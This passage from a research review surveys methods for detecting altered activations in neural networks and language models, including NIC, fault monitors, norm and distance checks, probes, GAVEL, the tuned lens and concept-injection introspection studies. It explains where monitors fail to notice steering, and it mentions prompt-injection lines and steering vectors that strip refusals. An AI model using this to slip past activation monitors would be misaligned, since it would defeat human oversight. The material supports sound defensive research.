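Two years later, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, tested NIC and seven other detectors in the same environment. They wrote their own set-up, with four datasets, and generated the attacks without any knowledge of the detectors. For attackers who knew everything about the classifier itself, NIC's average results were:

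| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.84% | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 78.65% | 10.08% |
| SVHN house numbers | 85.67% | 9.99% |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 100% | 10.09% |

NIC had the highest average detection rate of the eight detectors on every dataset, but it had more false alarms than several of them. Feature squeezing, a detector that compares the network's outputs for a picture and for simplified copies of it, flagged only about 5% of normal pictures.

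NIC's detection rates also varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, it detected 43.64% of the pictures made with the weakest version of FGSM and all of the pictures made with several other attacks. Ma and colleagues had reported 100% detection for FGSM on that dataset. When the attackers could see only the classifier's inputs and outputs, NIC averaged 58.16% on CIFAR-10, while the best detector, SFAD, averaged 93.04%.

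Aldahdooh and colleagues say their results are largely consistent with the original ones and attribute the difference to settings they did not tune because NIC took so long to train. The untuned settings may explain much of the gap, but an operator with a large network would have the same trouble tuning NIC. The perfect score on Tiny ImageNet is also odd, because its images are more varied than CIFAR-10's and come from 200 classes instead of ten. The review rated NIC "high" for training effort, storage and delay, and the team skipped one group of NIC tests because of these demands.

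So the original detection rates are best read as what NIC achieved when carefully tuned for particular networks. The retest supports the finding that adversarial pictures often leave traces in the activations, but it gives less reason to expect a detection rate above 90% on a new network.

### From hostile pictures to altered activations

An edit made during a run could produce activations that no picture would. NIC uses only activations, so it could flag such an edit if the values or the sequence of provisional classes became unusual enough, but its detection rates don't measure how often it would. An altered picture affects the run from the first layer on, whereas an edit halfway through leaves the earlier layers normal, so fewer of NIC's scores can reflect it. The provenance invariants also use only the probabilities of a fixed set of classes, which a language model writing free text doesn't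 have.

Research on hardware faults provides better evidence, because these faults alter the computation itself. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes flipped bits in stored weights from flipped bits in the temporary memory that holds layer outputs, and checks whether activations stay within their normal range. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) tests both kinds of flip on networks that classify pictures or locate objects in them.

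The monitor summarises each layer in 11 numbers: the smallest activation total, the largest, and nine evenly spaced steps between them. It compares these numbers with the limits seen in fault-free runs. Image noise tends to shift many activations slightly, while a harmful memory fault typically makes a few of them enormous. A decision tree, which is a short series of threshold tests, then determines whether the run is faulty.

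With all layers monitored, the decision tree caught at least 98% of the faults that changed a network's output, and at least 96% of its alarms were correct. Monitoring only two or three layers worked almost as well, and the extra running time could be as low as 0.3%. This is far less than NIC adds, but the task was easier in two ways. Geissler and colleagues trained the decision tree on faulty runs as well as normal ones, and the faults that mattered were usually extreme. Only about 1–3% of random bit flips changed the output, nearly always because they hit one of the bits that set a number's scale. In the 32-bit format used here, flipping the highest of those bits turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

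Deliberate bit flips can be more selective. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes a monitor, built into the processor, that uses statistics from each layer's activations to detect such attacks on image networks and language models. It reports high detection rates, though repairing the damage worked only partly for deep language models. Someone steering a language model can choose the direction and size of the steering vector, while an attacker who flips bits can make only the changes that bit flips allow. Neither NIC nor these fault monitors were tested on steering.

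## Can norms, probes or layer-to-layer prediction reveal a steered pass?

A statistical check on a language model can measure how far an internal state lies from normal ones, use probes to read particular properties from it, or compare what different layers predict. Steering changes the state directly, so any of these might reveal it. But researchers have mostly tested such checks on hostile inputs, such as misleading prompts and altered pictures, and good results on those don't establish how often the checks would detect edited activations.

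### The length of a state is a weak clue

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In the toy network, the normal state after layer 1 is (1, 4), with a norm of 4.12. Steering changes it to (3, 2), with a norm of 3.61. Because steering shortens the state, an alarm for unusually long states would miss it. The untampered run on (4, 1) produces a much longer state, (4, 9), with a norm of 9.85.

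Norms tend to grow with depth because every layer adds a vector to the residual stream, which makes the stream's vector longer unless the two point in largely opposite directions. In the toy network's normal run, the norm goes from 2.24 to 4.12 to 4.47. This growth does little harm in most current models because they rescale the state before each layer uses it, but a norm check needs separate limits for each layer.

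A few of the numbers in a state can also be far larger than the rest. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports two such outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B. They appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation in the state. It is less clear why training produces such dimensions, but models seem to depend on them, since removing one can badly damage performance.

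Suppose a state has a norm of 100, and someone adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The new norm is √(100² + 10²) ≈ 100.5, an increase of 0.5%. If the norm varies by even a few per cent across ordinary prompts, a norm check won't detect this increase. An added vector is usually close to perpendicular to the state, because two unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions nearly always are.

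Outlier dimensions can hide a relatively large change in the other dimensions. If a vector has a norm of 100 and two of its dimensions have values of 70 each, the other dimensions have a combined norm of only about 14. Adding a vector of length 10 to those dimensions raises their norm to about 17, a 22% increase, but raises the total norm by only 0.5%.

A strong steering vector may increase a state's norm enough to be detected. In their puzzle experiments, Shih and colleagues compared a steering vector with their much narrower edit of the same state. The steering vector was 2.19 times as long as the edit and left a state 1.68 times as long. But it produced the intended next state less often (on 64% of test items in one puzzle, compared with 80% for the edit). An edit's length is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change the model's behaviour.

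### Measuring distance in standard deviations

A better measure accounts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. If untampered states have a standard deviation of 20 in one direction and 2 in another, a shift of 8 is 0.4 standard deviations in the first direction but 4 in the second.

The covariance matrix, written Σ, records how much each number in the state varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance uses it to measure how far a state h lies from the average state μ:

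distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the state normally changes little. This keeps the outlier dimensions from dominating the result, as they do in a plain norm.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa used the same idea to derive how easy a steering vector should be to detect. For a vector v added at strength α, the signal-to-noise ratio is:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

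The SNR is the number of standard deviations by which steering moves the best possible score. If v has length 1 and points along a direction with a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4), then vᵀΣ⁻¹v is 1/4, its square root is 1/2, and the SNR is α/2.

Suppose the alarm goes off when the score is more than 3 standard deviations above its average. If the scores follow a bell curve, this gives a false positive rate of 0.13%. The detection rate is the share of the steered scores' bell curve, now centred on the SNR, that lies above 3:

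| Strength α | SNR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 16% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | 84% |

The detection rate therefore rises steeply over a fairly narrow range of strengths. In the direction with a standard deviation of 20, α = 8 gives an SNR of 0.4 and a detection rate of about 0.5%.

These figures are optimistic because the derivation assumes that the checker has both the steering direction and the average state for prompts like the one being checked. Without the direction, the checker must test for departures in every direction at once, and thousands of small, ordinary departures can hide a modest shift. If the checker uses a single average over all kinds of prompts, the differences between prompts count as normal variation and make the standard deviations larger.

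The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For a stream of 3,584 numbers, it has about 6.4 million distinct entries, and it can't be inverted unless the checker has collected more than 3,584 states.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa acknowledge that the bell-curve model is not exact. They tested its predictions using models trained to report steering, not an outside check that computes Σ.

### Steered states are unnatural, but perhaps not by much

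Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost always takes a model to a state that no prompt could produce. A model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. The exact states they can produce are also finite in number, with gaps between them, and a steered state almost never matches one exactly. A complete list of those states would therefore expose steering in almost every case.

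The proof covers random steering vectors and the common kind made by subtracting one average activation from another. If the model's training started from random weights, the probability that a steered state exactly matches another prompt's state is zero. Even if someone chooses a vector to produce a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one steering vector that stops a model from refusing requests and another that gives it an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. Their search tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position until the activations match, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from untampered activations but failed at the first token every time when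 the activations were steered.

However, when the search had to choose the nearest token at each position, it usually reproduced the original prompt. The steered states matched no prompt exactly, but they were closer to the original prompt's states than to those of other prompts. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a steered state can come to a natural one.

That gap matters because harmless rounding also moves a state off the exact list. The proof assumes infinitely precise activations, which real computers do not have. A test on a model with weights compressed to 4 bits gave the same result as the other tests, but changing the batch size can alter bfloat16 activations by about 1%. A check must therefore again measure a state's distance from natural ones and compare it with a threshold.

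Similar behaviour doesn't imply similar activations either. Mishra and colleagues gave one model up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests. With 32 or more, the model often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples increased.

Shih and colleagues tested whether steering works by recreating the state that a model normally reaches when it performs a task. If it does, copying that natural state into a single layer should work too, but it hardly did. The steering vectors were many times longer than the natural changes, and they gave 54% of the benefit of patching that layer and all later ones in the Qwen model and 82% in the Llama model.

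In the Llama model, the vector for the task worked, but other vectors of the same length had little or no benefit. In the Qwen model, three other meaningful directions worked at least as well as the task vector, so watching for one known direction may miss steering in another direction that has the same effect. The unusual length of the vectors suggests that a distance check could work, but Shih and colleagues did not run a detector.

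How unnatural steering looks may also depend on the method. Adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line, while natural activations may lie on a curved surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that straight-line steering produced outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along the surface kept them close. It compared outputs, so it doesn't show whether the steered activations would pass a distance check.

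### Probes work best on the right direction

A probe measures only one direction, which avoids the problem of measuring them all. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) studied picture borders that make a model behave as if someone had steered it, and tested whether probes could detect these borders in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts pictures and text.

Each probe measured the residual stream's projection onto a chosen direction at the last prompt token. It raised an alarm when the projection fell outside the range found with ordinary borders, with the limits set to allow 5% false alarms. On 96 new prompts, a probe on the direction that a border imitated raised an alarm 91–100% of the time, depending on the border.

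Probes on random directions did much worse. Bissenali and colleagues tried 100 for each border, and the median detection rate ranged from 6% to 49% across borders. Probes for other personas often fired too, because the persona directions overlap. A border of random noise triggered alarms on at most 7% of prompts, so the probes were not just reacting to any unfamiliar border.

One probe also became much worse at its usual job of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This probe, which uses the refusal direction, normally separates them with an AUROC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from guessing. With a border that made the model more compliant, the AUROC fell to 0.55. An operator relying on this probe would have missed many harmful requests just when the model was more likely to comply with them.

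Hostile inputs, not edited activations, triggered all of these alarms. The results for a known direction may apply to steering, since the probe measures the same kind of shift. The results for random directions are less likely to apply, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any single added vector.

### Combining probes with rules

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, combine many small observations about a model's activations through written rules. They define 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing tax. GAVEL works in four steps:

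1. For each element, the model revises short example texts while thinking about that element.
2. GAVEL records the outputs of the attention modules in several consecutive layers as the model writes.
3. A small neural network learns to recognise the elements from these activations, and more than one can be present at a single token.
4. During a conversation, GAVEL keeps track of which elements have appeared and raises an alarm when they satisfy a rule.

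The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away information, requires the model to be creating content. The model must also be telling someone to click on, enter or provide something, or be dealing with personal information. A request for an ordinary newsletter meets only the first condition, unless the newsletter also tells readers to click on a link.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on conversations written by GPT-4.1 that covered nine categories of misuse. For each category, they also wrote 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and flagged at most 2% of the harmless conversations in any category. A classifier trained to recognise whole categories of misuse flagged 7% of the harmless conversations on average and 35% of those for phishing.

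The false positive rate on more ordinary conversations was 8.8% for one collection and 0.8% for another. An operator might find the higher rate hard to accept. Speed is less of a problem, since GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 the model needed per token.

Reading activations helped when the text was misleading. Rozenfeld and colleagues padded harmful conversations with harmless chatter and had GPT-4 judge the text. Its detection rate fell to 12% for delusional conversations and 15% for election propaganda. GAVEL, which reads activations, still caught more than 85% in every category. It also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although its training examples were in English.

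These were again hostile inputs, or conversations in which the model behaved badly. Steering a model into making threats might activate the threat element, but a user asking for threats would activate it too. Unlike CFI, which lists what a program may do, GAVEL's rules list forbidden behaviour, so steering towards something that no rule covers would raise no alarm. GAVEL can also respond to a violation by steering the model, and a tampering check on the same model would have to permit this.

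SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reported in July that GAVEL was still a research project and that its developers were about to present it at the Black Hat security conference.

### Following the answer through the layers

Another approach is to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer. In the toy network, we can do this by applying the final rule to each state. On the input (1, 2), the states (1, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 4) give "no", "no", "no". Steering after layer 1 gives "no", "yes", "yes". The answer can also change between layers in an untampered run, such as the one on (4, 1), which gives "yes", "no", "yes", so a check has to learn which changes are normal.

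In a language model, we can take the state at any layer and apply the step that normally turns the final state into token probabilities. This method, the logit lens, is unreliable because different layers may represent the same information differently. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a correction for each layer, which they call the tuned lens:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The matrix A and the vector b translate a state from that layer into the form that the final step takes as input. Training adjusts only A and b, not the model, to bring the early prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The predictions from each layer form the prediction trajectory, which usually moves smoothly towards the final answer.

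Belrose and colleagues tested whether trajectories could reveal prompt injection, in which text planted in the input gives the model new instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a line telling it to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the probability of each answer choice. They trained their anomaly detectors only on normal prompts, as in NIC.

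For comparison, they also used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance at the middle layer. Five of the nine tasks show the range of AUROCs:

| Task | Accuracy without and with the injected line | Prediction trajectory | Distance at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1%, 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9%, 49.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5%, 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8%, 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
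| SciQ | 95.5%, 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Trajectories worked almost perfectly on some tasks but poorly on others, often where the attack was less successful. The simpler distance check usually did as well or better. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two, because the trajectory covers every layer with only a few numbers, while the distance check uses thousands of numbers from a single layer. Every hostile prompt contained nearly the same extra line, so the distance check may partly have been detecting unusual text.

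A separate experiment edited activations by replacing part of a small Pythia model's state with values from another input, then compared the effects on the lens's prediction and on the model's final output. The two tended to change in similar ways, especially in later layers. This suggests that a check based on the lens should react to edits that affect the answer, but the experiment did not measure how often an anomaly detector would flag such edits.

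### Recording a run as a graph

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) was inspired by operating system audit logs, which record events such as a program opening a file. It records a forward pass as an inference provenance graph, in which the nodes are the active neurons and the edges are the weights through which one neuron influenced another.

DeepProv collects these graphs for normal and hostile inputs to image and malware classifiers. It then uses a graph neural network to find the nodes and edges that contribute most to the difference between the two sets. It repairs the classifier by changing or switching off some activations during later runs, without editing the weights. Repairs to a single layer improved accuracy on hostile inputs by about 55% on average. An integrity check would have to include these repairs, too, in its list of permitted changes.

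*NeuroTrace* uses the graphs for detection. It keeps neurons, or groups of them, whose activation exceeds a threshold and stores summary statistics for each, including its average and norm. A graph neural network then learns from labelled examples to tell normal runs from hostile ones. Unlike NIC, it needs examples of attacks during training.

For a small image classifier, each graph had about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges. The detector caught 89–99% of adversarial images, depending on the attack, at a false positive rate of 1%. Each test included only 200 normal images, so a 1% rate means two false alarms. The attacks could also make large changes to each pixel, up to 30% of its full range.

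Even when trained only on attacks that used the classifier's internal details, the detector caught 93–100% of attacks that did not use them, again with a 1% false-alarm rate.

*NeuroTrace* says in one place that extracting a graph from the image classifier takes 15–25 milliseconds, and in another that it takes 16–21 seconds. It recommends the method mainly for examining runs after they finish, which fits the longer times. It leaves language models, whose graphs would be much larger, to future work. Neither *DeepProv* nor *NeuroTrace* tested whether its method detects edited activations.

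### A check must cover the step where the edit happens

A check on how one layer's state leads to the next can detect an edit directly only if it compares a state from before the edit with one from after it. Comparing only states from after the edit would show nothing wrong, as in the steered toy run.

The puzzle experiments by Shih and colleagues show the same thing in real language models, which correctly applied the next move to a state the researchers had altered. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the move, the prediction changed to match. A Mistral model followed the altered state on 93% of items in one puzzle and 94% in the other. In one puzzle, when the original model wrote out the later steps itself, it continued correctly from the altered state on about 86% of items at each of the next three steps.

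The published checks cover different parts of a run, and none of the tests in this table edited activations:

| Check | What it reads | What the tests changed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (Belrose and colleagues) | The state at one middle layer | Prompts |
| Direction probes (Bissenali and colleagues) | One direction at the last prompt token | Picture borders |
| GAVEL | Attention outputs in consecutive layers, at every generated token | Conversations |
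| Tuned lens | Answer probabilities at every layer | Prompts |
| *NeuroTrace* | Active neurons throughout the network | Pictures and data about programs |

GAVEL reads the outputs of the attention modules instead of the residual stream, so it could detect a vector added to the stream only through the vector's effect on later attention outputs. The tuned lens covers every layer, but it could miss an edit that has little effect on the listed answers.

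A norm check, distance check or probe needs only one state, so it can also work several layers after the edit if the change is still visible there. Shih and colleagues found signs that it often is. When they added a steering vector and subtracted it a few layers later, its task-specific effect disappeared. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, which suggests that many of the layers in between still depended on it.

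Later layers may also partly correct the change. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations fall into separate regions, called basins, and that successive layers pull a disturbed state back into one of them. On this account, steering works when it pushes the state into a different basin. A late check might then find an ordinary state that belongs to a different prompt, like (4, 9) in the toy network. An operator who does not know where an edit might occur would have to check many layers, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

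## Can a model notice changes to its own activations?

The checks described so far monitor a model from outside. It may also be possible to ask the model whether its activations have been changed. Its later layers process the altered state, so the alteration might affect its answer. Such a check would need no probes and no stored description of normal states. Researchers have tested the idea by editing activations directly, so their results are more relevant to tampering than results from tests with hostile prompts.

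### The concept-injection test

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the standard test, called concept injection. It is steering with a question attached:

1. Build a topic vector for a word such as "bread".
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations.
3. Ask, "Do you detect an injected thought?", while adding the vector to the residual stream.
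4. Ask the same question without adding anything, and compare the answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, said it detected an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a steered model tends to talk about whatever it is steered towards, so it could otherwise work out the answer from its own words. In one trial, the model denied any injection, brought up "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then changed its answer.

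Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all now several generations old. The best two, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials when he used the injection strength and layer that worked best. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. The models noticed something more often than the 20% success rate suggests, since a success also required naming the injected concept correctly.

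To check whether the vectors simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to anything, Lindsey injected them while asking it unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The model did not say yes more often.

The test worked only within a limited range of injection strengths. Weak injections usually went unreported, and strong ones could make the model babble about the concept or produce garbled text. Random vectors had to be much longer than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only 9 out of 100. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said yes in 20% of normal runs and 42% of injected ones. Only 2 of the 50 injected replies suggested it had noticed the concept.

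### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. The rates, which exclude garbled and off-topic replies, depended heavily on which layer received the vector.

| Model | Detected an injection, by layer | Named the concept, by layer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
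| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The absence of false positives is encouraging, though samples this small can't rule out a rate of several per cent.

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models were reading the content of the injected vector, their wrong guesses should at least be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald therefore argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it.

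A second experiment supports this. Before asking the question, the researchers replaced the model's previous reply, "Ok", with the concept word, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. Content-agnostic detection would be enough for an integrity check, which doesn't have to identify the vector.

Control questions suggest that some of steered Qwen's yes answers came from a general bias toward saying yes. At many layers, it was just as likely to say yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection. Even at one of the better settings, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It said yes more often than that when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so the bias does not fully explain its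 answers.

In a smaller model, a general shift toward answering "yes" may fully explain the apparent ability to detect injections. *Detecting the Disturbance*, by Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), reports an apparent accuracy of 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B after adjusting for the model's usual preference for "no". But the same injections pushed the model almost equally toward "yes" on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. At the strongest setting, they raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for the injection question and 3.22 for the others. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, by Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), concludes that the yes-or-no test is unsuitable for small models.

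A biased "yes" is poor evidence of introspection, but it could still work as an alarm if it occurred only in tampered runs. However, the alarm would depend on which way a particular vector pushed the answer. In Hahami and colleagues' experiment, injections from layer 8 onwards moved the average answer slightly towards "no".

The same small model did much better when asked to locate the injection. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences, injected a vector into the activations for one of them, and asked which one. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A general preference for "yes" can't explain that result. The model could locate injections only in the first few layers, and it did no better than chance beyond layer 8.

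### Evidence carriers and gates

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated how an injected vector leads Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, to answer "yes". They injected vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37, then used transcoders to study how the later MLPs processed them. Transcoders are trained approximations of an MLP that divide its work among many separate features. The researchers found two groups of features that mattered to this answer.

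Gate features, in later layers, push the answer towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. Evidence carriers, mostly in the layers soon after the injection, become more active as it gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Each carrier responds to vectors in a particular direction. For example, one that responds to an injection of "granite" normally responds to geological terms. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, so a wide variety of vectors can activate some of them.

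The model therefore outputs "no" by default, and detects an injection only when the carriers suppress the gates enough. When Macar and colleagues returned the gates to their normal values during injected runs, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs with no injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the carriers' response made the most important gate about twice as active.

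A transcoder only approximates a model's computation, so its features may not match that computation exactly. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided this problem by studying attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module. They either injected a vector at one of ten positions or injected nothing, then asked three models to name the position or answer "none". Changing the output of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether a model reported a position at all. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named. This again separates detecting a change from identifying what or where it was.

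### Where the ability comes from

Macar and colleagues tested published copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from several stages of training to see when detection appeared. After pretraining, the model often claimed to detect an injection whether or not there was one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies, did not help. After the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two replies, the false positive rate was close to zero and the model detected a moderate share of injections.

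The model seems to learn detection from the comparison between better and worse replies. Macar and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned model with DPO on a small set of reply pairs, and its detection rate was then 14.4 percentage points above its false positive rate. When they trained it on only the better reply from each pair, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false positive rate.

Other evidence suggests that this ability begins earlier, during pretraining. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations for one of two sentences, by adding random noise or setting some values to zero, and asked the model which sentence was affected. All eight models reached about 80% accuracy or better, and most got every answer right at some strengths of disturbance. OLMo could already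 do this better than chance after pretraining.

Asking "which one?" tells the model that something has changed, so it doesn't have to decide whether to report a change. Fornasiere and colleagues also asked a yes-or-no question about a single sentence. Without a disturbance, the models answered yes at most 12.6% of the time. With the strongest noise that still left them able to answer simple questions, most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. OLMo rarely answered yes, and the researchers found that DPO had made it less likely to do so when uncertain without making it less sensitive. For noise, at least, DPO may mainly have raised the threshold for reporting a change.

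These results matter for accidental faults, which are more likely to resemble noise than a concept vector. But the researchers disturbed every layer for every token in the sentence, a much larger change than a single flipped bit.

Macar and colleagues also found that models can detect more than they normally report. Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems to also teach it to deny having thoughts or internal states. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusal, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They then trained a single vector to add to the model's activations in every run. On 100 concepts not used in training, this vector raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points, with no false positives.

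### Training models to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report steering, using an adapter for each model. The training examples covered 500 concepts at six strengths. Half of the steering examples contained a concept vector, and the model had to name the concept. The others included normal runs, random vectors and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the models' general abilities.

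They then tested the models on 121 new concepts, adding each vector at the last token of the prompt:

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
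| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model gave a false positive in this test. In a separate test of token positions, Gemma had false positive rates of 6%, 4% and 5% for the first, middle and last tokens. The main test also added its vectors at the last token, so position alone can't explain the difference between the two tests. Depth also affected the false positive rate. When the researchers trained and tested Gemma with vectors added a quarter of the way through the network, it reported steering in every run, including all the normal ones.

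Detection rose sharply with strength, as the signal-to-noise formula predicts. Gemma detected none of the vectors at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

Detection depended just as much on direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors in several other ways, all with the same length as the training vectors. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Gemma detected 64–96% of vectors whose similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. Its behavior resembles that of a probe that works on one family of directions and misses the rest.

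The training had also taught the models to ignore random vectors, and Gemma ignored 94% of them. That was sensible in a study of whether models can recognise concepts, but an integrity check would need to report random vectors too, because adding one without permission is still tampering.

Steering changed Gemma's activations, and for every concept this change gradually turned towards the same direction. Its cosine similarity to that direction rose from about 0.2 at the layer where the vector was added to about 0.75 at the last layer. Before this training, the model already transformed the vectors in a similarly regular way. The training appears to have redirected an existing process towards an answer about steering, rather than creating a new one.

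### What the training cost

Gemma paid heavily for its new ability. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models lost less. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tried applying only part of the adapter's change to Gemma's weights:

| Share of the change applied | Detection | MMLU | GSM8K |
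|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 70% | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 50% | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0% | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |

At 90%, Gemma kept its full detection rate and recovered some of its other abilities, but its maths was still far worse than before. No setting in the table has both a high detection rate and scores close to the original model's.

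The trained models were also easier to steer. The researchers asked five models 150 factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer. Averaged over several strengths, the steering worked on the original Gemma 14.1% of the time and on the trained one 39.6% of the time. The other four models also became more susceptible, by 4.3 to 13.6 percentage points.

This is partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers made no sense. The trained models stayed fluent under the same steering and more often gave the wrong answers that the researchers had chosen. That is arguably worse for someone reading the output, since nonsense is easier to spot.

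The training also weakened refusals. Without steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the original. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to, so this may have little to do with steering in particular.

Detecting steering and resisting it are therefore separate abilities. A model that detects steering doesn't need to resist it if another system stops the run when the model raises an alarm. But these models would perform worse in normal runs and be easier to manipulate whenever detection failed.

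### Recovering without being asked

Steered models sometimes correct themselves without being asked about tampering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering each generated token towards something unrelated. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of "the position of the bodies", then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a much better explanation, although the steering continued. Hodgeson also describes this example in *Endogenous Steering Resistance* (2026).

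Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. This improvement rate was below 1% for the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised the restart rate to 31.7% and the improvement rate to 14.8%.

McKenzie and colleagues found that reading off-topic text is enough to make a model restart its answer, so a restart need not be a response to the altered activations. They gave the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to the same model without steering it. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in comparable steered runs, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

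The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers kept steering the model while it continued from different starting texts, and scored how relevant each continuation was. Relevance was 8.7 with no starting text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Starting from on-topic text therefore explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from something internal that counteracts the steering.

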